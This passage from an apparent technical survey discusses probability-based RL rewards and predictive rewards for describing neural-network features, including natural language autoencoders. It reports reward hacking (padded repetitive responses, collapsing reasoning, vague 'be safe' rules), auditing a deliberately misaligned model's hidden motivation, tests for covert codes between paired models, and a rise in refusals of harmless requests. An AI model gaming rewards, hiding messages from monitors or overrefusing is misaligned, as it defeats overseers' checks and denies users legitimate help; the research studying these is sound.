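Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replaced the product of the reference answer's token probabilities with their mean. In their example, the tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, while the mean only moves from 0.54 to 0.55. A single unexpected word in the reference, such as a synonym, therefore lowers the score less.

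The mean no longer equals the expected exact-match reward, and it can be high even when the reasoning is wrong. Once the program has supplied "golden", the policy can easily predict "winged warbler". If "winged" and "warbler" each have a probability of 0.99, reasoning that gives "golden" a probability of only 0.02 still earns a reward of 0.67.

Yu and colleagues compute the score with reasoning, r, and a baseline score without it, r′. The reward is r − r′, limited to between 0 and 1, so it is positive only if the reasoning makes the reference answer more probable.

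**Taking the logarithm.** JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, aims to raise the logarithm of the reference's overall probability, averaged over all the reasoning the policy might write. Samples don't give an unbiased estimate of that gradient, so JEPO maximises a lower bound instead. For n attempts z₁ to zₙ, the bound is the expected value of

log( (1/n) × sum over i of π(y* | x, zᵢ) )

With n = 1, the bound is the average log-probability, which by Jensen's inequality can't exceed the target, the logarithm of the average probability. More attempts bring the bound closer to the target. If two attempts give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the average of the logarithms is −3.51, but the logarithm of the average is −0.80. One bad attempt lowers the single-attempt bound much more than it lowers the target.

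JEPO's supervised term, unlike VeriFree's, does not shrink when the reasoning is bad. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* objects that this could teach a policy to write "6" after reasoning that leads to 7. Tang and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 or less on the supervised term worked best for short answers, and they suspect that larger weights made the policy memorise the reference answers.

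**Scoring a sampled answer after all.** Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, have the policy write an answer a, and reward it by how probable the reference is after the kind of reasoning that leads to a:

reward = sum over j of π(a | x, zⱼ) π(y* | x, zⱼ) / sum over j of π(a | x, zⱼ)

The average reward is still the same as with exact match, but a different wording can now earn credit. Suppose the policy produces reasoning A from the table and another attempt that gives "blue-winged warbler" a probability of 0.95 and "golden-winged warbler" 0.05. "Vermivora chrysoptera" then receives a reward of 0.40, and the wrong species receives 0.08.

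But with A and B together, the wrong species earns 0.52, more than the scientific name (0.40) or even the reference (0.49). The formula rewards answers that come from the same reasoning as the reference, whether they are synonyms or names the policy can't tell apart. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, where the correct count was 14, the wrong answer 13 earned 0.313 and the right answer earned 0.752.

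### Comparisons with rules and judges

The first three rows of the next table come from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* and show accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The others come from Yu and colleagues and show averages over seven benchmarks of science, mathematics and general knowledge.

| Model | Before training | Rules | Judge | VeriFree | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3 | not tested | 47.0 | 46.9 | not tested |
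| Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | not tested | 63.0 | 63.5 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8 | not tested | 65.9 | 67.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 49.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | not tested | not tested | 42.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | not tested | not tested | 26.0 |

VeriFree roughly matched a 1.5B judge in the first study but scored lower than one in the second. The judge-trained model in the second study came from the *General-Reasoner* project, so it may have differed in more than the reward. Gupta and Joshi warn that the same probability method gets different scores in papers that use different graders. RLPR beat rule-based rewards by 0.7 to 3.8 points on all three models. Many of the test questions are multiple choice, so these results mainly show that the policies reasoned better, not that the reward recognised more wordings.

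Yu and colleagues tested recognition more directly. People marked eight responses to each of 50 general questions, and the researchers measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one, counting ties as half. The rules scored 0.61 and the judge 0.69, while Gupta and Joshi put the probability reward at about 0.90. For a matcher that only accepts or rejects, this measure equals (1 + t − f)/2, so the rules had an average t − f of only 0.22. The probability reward can do well here even though it ignores the answer the policy writes, because good reasoning usually makes the reference wording fairly probable even if the policy words its answer differently.

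In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with exact match. They trained two 3B models on two sets of mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem and two random seeds. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy when the policy always chose its most likely next token, and the second is accuracy when it sampled tokens instead.

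| Model and problems | Exact match | Product | Token average | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 44.0 / 38.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 39.2 / 28.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

When models chose the likeliest token at each step, the probability rewards did at least as well as exact match in 11 of 12 cases, mostly by small margins. When models sampled their tokens, the logarithm lowered scores by 7 to 13 points. The logarithm trains the policy to keep some probability on less likely answers, and random sampling sometimes picks one that is wrong. Suppose one of two names is right 70% of the time and the other 30%. Under the product, putting a probability of 0.99 on the likelier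 name earns an average of 0.70, while splitting the probability 70/30 earns 0.58. Under the logarithm, the split earns more, averaging −0.61 against −1.39. A developer who trains with the logarithm should therefore have the finished model choose its likeliest tokens.

In the other 2026 comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained 4B and 8B Qwen3 models on 50,000 non-mathematical questions. Training with their reward led to a higher average score than training with exact match, VeriFree, rules or a trained judge, and only combining their reward with rules did better. On mathematics, their reward performed about the same as rules.

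Training can also combine rule-based checks with probabilities. Tang and colleagues trained a 70B model on a set of problems where a program could check at most 60% of them. They used the program's verdicts, but switched to JEPO for any problem where the program accepted none of the attempts. The combined method did about as well as the rules alone on answers the program could check, and better once a judge rechecked the rejected answers. *GeneralThinker* (2026) likewise uses the reference's log-probability, because a judge's yes-or-no verdicts give too little signal.

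### Long references and vanishing reasoning

The product of the token probabilities becomes very small when the reference is long. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003. VeriFree avoids the problem by training only on references of fewer than seven tokens. When Yu and colleagues replaced RLPR's average with a likelihood based on the product, accuracy on the science benchmark TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that training Llama with the product as the reward did not improve its mathematical proofs.

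The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) considers logarithms more practical for long references. With the logarithm, Llama learned to predict the proofs, but its reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9 and it ended up no better than a model trained simply to copy them. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trace the shrinking to the start of training, when shorter reasoning happened to coincide with a higher probability for the reference. Penalising short reasoning preserved its length but hurt the results. When Tang and colleagues trained roughly ten times longer with larger batches, JEPO eventually predicted proofs better than supervised training did, so the collapse may not be inevitable.

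### References that are probable anyway

Some reference answers are likely regardless of the reasoning the policy writes before them. If "no" already has a probability of 0.6 without reasoning, all attempts may score between 0.55 and 0.65. GRPO will then magnify these small differences, which could come from phrasing alone.

RLPR's baseline only partly addresses this. Every attempt at a question has the same baseline, so subtracting it has no effect once GRPO has subtracted the group's average. The limit at zero does have an effect, because it gives all unhelpful reasoning the same reward. Removing the baseline lowered RLPR's score by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva, a mathematics and science benchmark. The drop fits the concern, but the test did not separate common references from rare ones.

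### Reasoning that already contains an answer

If the reasoning ends with "so this is Vermivora chrysoptera", the policy will probably repeat that name, and the appended "golden-winged warbler" becomes improbable. A correct conclusion worded differently from the reference could then receive almost no reward, even if the policy would have given the reference a reasonable probability without that sentence. A policy might also learn to state the answer in the reference wording immediately and skip the reasoning. Both effects are predictions from the formula. The collapse on long proofs shows that reasoning can disappear, but it doesn't show that early answers caused the disappearance.

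This method at least gives no reward for empty answers, because the policy doesn't choose the text whose probability sets the reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a reward where the policy did choose that text, by adding a bonus for responses to which the original model assigned high probability. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens as the policy filled its responses with predictable repetition, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

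## Can a description be rewarded for what it predicts?

The probability reward, like every matcher before it, needs a correct reference answer. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often don't have one. They want a short description of what some part of a network responds to, and the stored label for that part is usually another model's guess. A *predictive reward* scores a description by how well a second model can use it to predict or reconstruct the thing described, so it doesn't need the label.

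### Labels that are guesses

When a network processes a text or an image, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A neuron is one position in that list, and a feature is a direction in the space of all such lists. To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set. The autoencoder doesn't name these directions, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a direction most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. They can use the same method to name what an unlabelled classifier detects.

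The public database Neuronpedia holds many such labels, and some are poor. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B labelled "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The feature did not respond to a text that a language model wrote to fit that label, but it responded strongly to a text about the programming language Dart. Rewarding a policy for agreeing with the stored label would have steered it away from the better description.

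### Predicting where a feature is active

The scoring prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) shows the usual procedure. A language model receives only the description and some texts, and predicts how active the feature will be, from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

reward = covariance(predicted, true) / (std(predicted) × std(true))

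Suppose a feature activates at 8 on mentions of the golden-winged warbler and the blue-winged warbler, and at 0 on mentions of a robin, an eagle, a trout and a bicycle. The predicting model predicts 10 for everything that fits the description and 0 for everything else.

| Description | Predictions, in the order above | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "New World warblers" | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| "Parulidae" | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
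| "golden-winged warbler" | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.63 |
| "birds" | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| "animals" | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 0.32 |

"Parulidae" is the scientific name of the New World warblers, so the two wordings lead to the same predictions and earn the same reward. No one has to list the alias, but the predicting model must be able to interpret it. The developer also doesn't have to decide how much a broader name is worth, as they would with class names for photographs, because "birds" loses reward for its wrong predictions about the robin and the eagle. A description that fits all six, such as "things", leads to the same prediction for each, so its correlation is undefined and a program would have to set it to 0.

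The result depends on which inputs the developer includes. Without the robin and the eagle, "birds" would also earn 1. If the two warblers were the only inputs from texts about leafy branches, "leafy branches" would earn 1 as well. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat a warning from the OpenAI researchers who first automated this kind of labelling: the test cannot distinguish what a feature responds to from something that accompanies it, so a label with a high score may fail on new data.

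### Beating the labels a model learned from

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues scored the same descriptions in both ways. They trained language models to take a feature's direction as input and write its description, without seeing any texts that activate the feature. The features came from Llama 3.1 8B and the training labels from Neuronpedia. On 1,550 features held back from training, an LLM judge rated how similar each description was to the stored label, and a simulator used the description to predict the feature's activations. Both scores are out of 100.

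| Source of the descriptions | Similarity to the label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 100.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 |

The best trained explainer predicted activations slightly better than labels of the kind it was trained on, by 2.3 points with a standard error of 0.8 on each score. Three other trained explainers also beat the labels. One plausible reason is that a label's individual mistakes are hard to predict from the feature's direction, so the models mostly learned what the labels got right.

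The two scores also rank the last two rows differently. Copying the label of the most similar training feature gives descriptions that resemble the stored labels more than the untrained model's do, but predict activations less well. (The researchers kept the best of the untrained model's five attempts for each feature, which gave it some advantage.) A policy rewarded for similarity would therefore sometimes learn to produce the less accurate description.

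The best score corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.46. Li and colleagues used the correlation only to test their models, which they trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning or preference training.

### Choosing descriptions by what they trigger

He and colleagues did use the feature's response in training. Their explainer first learned to copy Neuronpedia's labels, then wrote several descriptions of each new feature. Another language model wrote a few texts to fit each description. The researchers ran these texts through the target network and scored each description by the highest activation any of its texts produced. The highest-scoring description became the preferred one, and the rejected one was usually the best of those that scored clearly lower.

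The training method was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that works from fixed pairs and needs no reward during the update. For a preferred description w and a rejected one l, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where π is the explainer, π₀ a frozen copy of it, σ the logistic function and β a setting that controls drift from the copy. This makes w more probable and l less so. He and colleagues did this twice, using the improved explainer to write the descriptions for the second round.

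On two layers in each of three target models, texts written from SAEExplainer's descriptions activated the feature more reliably than texts written from Neuronpedia's labels, including labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That measure is close to the training score. SAEExplainer also scored higher on five of the six layers on a more independent measure of how well a description captures the inputs that activate the feature, though two of those leads were less than half a point. On one Llama layer, the first round of DPO raised this second measure by 20 points.

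Taking the highest activation tests whether a description can trigger the feature, but not whether the description is too narrow or too broad. In the warbler example, "golden-winged warbler" would score as high as "New World warblers", and so would "birds" if one of its texts mentioned a warbler. In the paper, SAEExplainer described one feature as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text with three such titles produced an activation of 12.44, four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's records. This is strong evidence that the word matters, but weaker evidence that film titles do, because a feature that responded to "Hates" anywhere could have given the same result.

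### Models that describe their own behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used a reinforcement learning method modelled on GRPO to reward a model for describing its own behaviour. In their simpler task, the model had learned to imitate flips of named coins with different biases, and then had to state a coin's probability of heads. The reward was the log-probability of the model's own flips under the stated bias. If the model had produced 70 heads in 100 flips, the reward would be −61.1 for stating 0.7, −69.3 for 0.5 and −76.5 for 0.9. On ten coins left out of this training, the agreement between stated and observed biases (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

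In the second task, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to write rules describing which requests it would refuse. An LLM jury, whose members applied different ethical theories, scored whether Llama's actual response complied with the rule. After Llama was trained, Gemini wrote new requests that Llama should refuse or answer if its rule was accurate. Llama refused 92% of those it should refuse, up from 36% before training, and answered 99% of the others.

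Simpler versions of the reward failed because the model often gave the same rule, "be safe", for every situation. Almost any response complies with that rule, so a jury that checks compliance can accept it every time. A reward based on correlation would give the rule no credit, because the rule leads to the same prediction for every request. Pres and colleagues prevented this problem by asking for rules in a fixed form (what the model won't write, what it will, and under which conditions), adding other rewards and limiting drift. The conflicting ethical theories were also meant to help, since jurors should disagree more about a vague rule than about a precise one.

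The training requests also have to include both some that the model complies with and some that it refuses. Qwen3 8B complied with so many requests that there was little evidence of what it would refuse, so a vague rule could score as well as a specific one. The warbler example has the same problem if the inputs include no other birds.

Pres and colleagues also did the reverse, training the model's responses to fit its rules. Successful attacks on a safety benchmark fell from 15% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. But an outside model predicted refusals less accurately with the rules than without them. A developer who wants better descriptions should therefore keep the model's behaviour fixed while training the descriptions.

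### Rebuilding an activation from text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no labels during reinforcement learning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector. If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ the reconstruction, the verbalizer's basic reward is

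reward = −|h − ĥ|²

When ĥ also has length 1, the reward equals 2cos(h, ĥ) − 2, so it depends only on the cosine similarity between the two activations. For the open models, the verbalizer learned through GRPO from several descriptions of each activation, while the reconstructor learned through ordinary regression to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. The reconstructor, which does the scoring, therefore adapts to what the verbalizer writes, whereas an LLM judge usually stays fixed during training.

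The reward does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading the text would be thinking about. They later penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries. In early runs without the initial training, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. This fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only a little. On one set of classification questions, a grader's accuracy when reading descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations rose from 83% to 86%.

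The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. They mentioned the other language well before the model used it, which led researchers to search the training data, where they found translated prompts with untranslated answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested automated auditors on a deliberately misaligned model. Auditors with NLAs found its hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without them.

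Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This succeeded about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". In a similar experiment, the user asked for an odd number but a scoring rule favoured even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that adding the difference may have the same effect as telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. On their reading, the experiment connects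 the activation to the model's choice but does not establish whether the activation is a belief.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain details that are not in the text the model was reading. One description of the rabbit rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Statements about themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens.

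In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, since a correct claim about the word a model is planning to write next might have no support in the text so far. But many are plainly wrong. For a text giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description included the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

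Names like "Gellell" and "Ellzell" can still earn reward because they resemble the true surname, and the reconstructor can learn which activations usually accompany such names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the reward favours truth to some extent. They also found that deleting false claims related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated false claims.

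The studies disagree about whether training leads to more made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, while Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved in all three models they retrained. The studies used different models and judges, which may explain the difference.

The clearest evidence that good reconstruction does not require true descriptions comes from Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026). They started an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B from only implausible statements, and it reconstructed activations almost as well as NLAs started from plausible ones, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A predictive reward scores two synonyms equally because both allow the same prediction, and it can score a false description as highly as a true one for the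 same reason.

### A reward for partial information

Lek and colleagues proposed a different reward, Flow-NLA, after finding that the original one can give an informative description no credit. A reconstructor that outputs a single vector does best by pointing towards the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, as do all four together. The best possible squared error is 2 with or without the description, so "horizontal" earns no reward.

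In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it came from "right". The reward is the negative of the total error across many noise levels, which approximates how probable the true activation is given the description. In this example, the reward for "horizontal" is about log 2, or 0.69, higher than the reward for an uninformative description.

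The table compares Flow-NLA with the original reward in the researchers' own runs.

| Model | Unsupported claims, original | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, original | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Unsupported claims fell by 9 to 17 points in all three models, and the descriptions contained fewer writing faults. They were about as useful for classification, but for two of the three models they were slightly less useful for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

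This evidence is promising but limited. Most claims remained unsupported, and much of the benefit came from preventing a rise in unsupported claims during training. One language model gave all the verdicts, and Lek and colleagues note that other differences between the setups make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone. The theory explains why the new reward can give credit for more information, but not why the claims should become truer. Flow-NLA does not check any claim against the text, so it can still reward an invented claim that helps prediction.

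### Tests for hidden meaning

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn together, they could develop a code in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the drop did not grow during training. Compressing the descriptions to two or three sentences hurt reconstruction more, but compression also removes ordinary information.

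*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result for one released NLA. When an outside model rewrote each description without changing its meaning, reconstruction worsened by only 2.1% as much as it did when the description was replaced with that of a different activation. Neither study found much sign of a code in the phrasing. But these tests would miss a false detail that the reconstructor uses as a signal, because a detail such as an invented king's name remains after paraphrase or translation.

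Denamganaï also used the reconstructor to choose between descriptions. It selected the right description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the right description with one claim made false, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time over 35 cases. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard error is 6.7 points, so the result is compatible with chance. The test treated the verbalizer's own text as the true version. If that text already contained invented claims, as the figures from Lek and colleagues suggest, adding one more might make little difference. Denamganaï proposed adding a reward for telling true descriptions from false ones, but did not test it.

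### Words that work only for machines

A label can also reliably affect a model even when it is an ordinary word that means something else to people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to Gemma 3 4B and adjusted only that word's vector until asking for an answer described by the word produced a single sentence. They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word, and it listed "lack" among them.

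Hewitt and colleagues tested the synonym "lack" by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary requests. Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers fell from 37 sentences to 4, even though that model had never encountered the new word. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Their effects were often partial. For a new word that made Gemma give wrong answers, the synonym "tiny" moved the model about a quarter of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples.

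Hewitt and colleagues used this test to check descriptions, not to train a policy. Used as a reward, it would give "lack" credit as a name for brevity. A second model might not expose the problem, since Gemini responded to "lack" as Gemma did, although Google made both. Replacing "lack" with an ordinary synonym such as "shortage" could help, because a large drop in the score would suggest that the score did not come from the word's usual meaning. The developer can also have people make some of the predictions, since someone who knew only that the new word meant "lack" would have no reason to expect a one-sentence answer.
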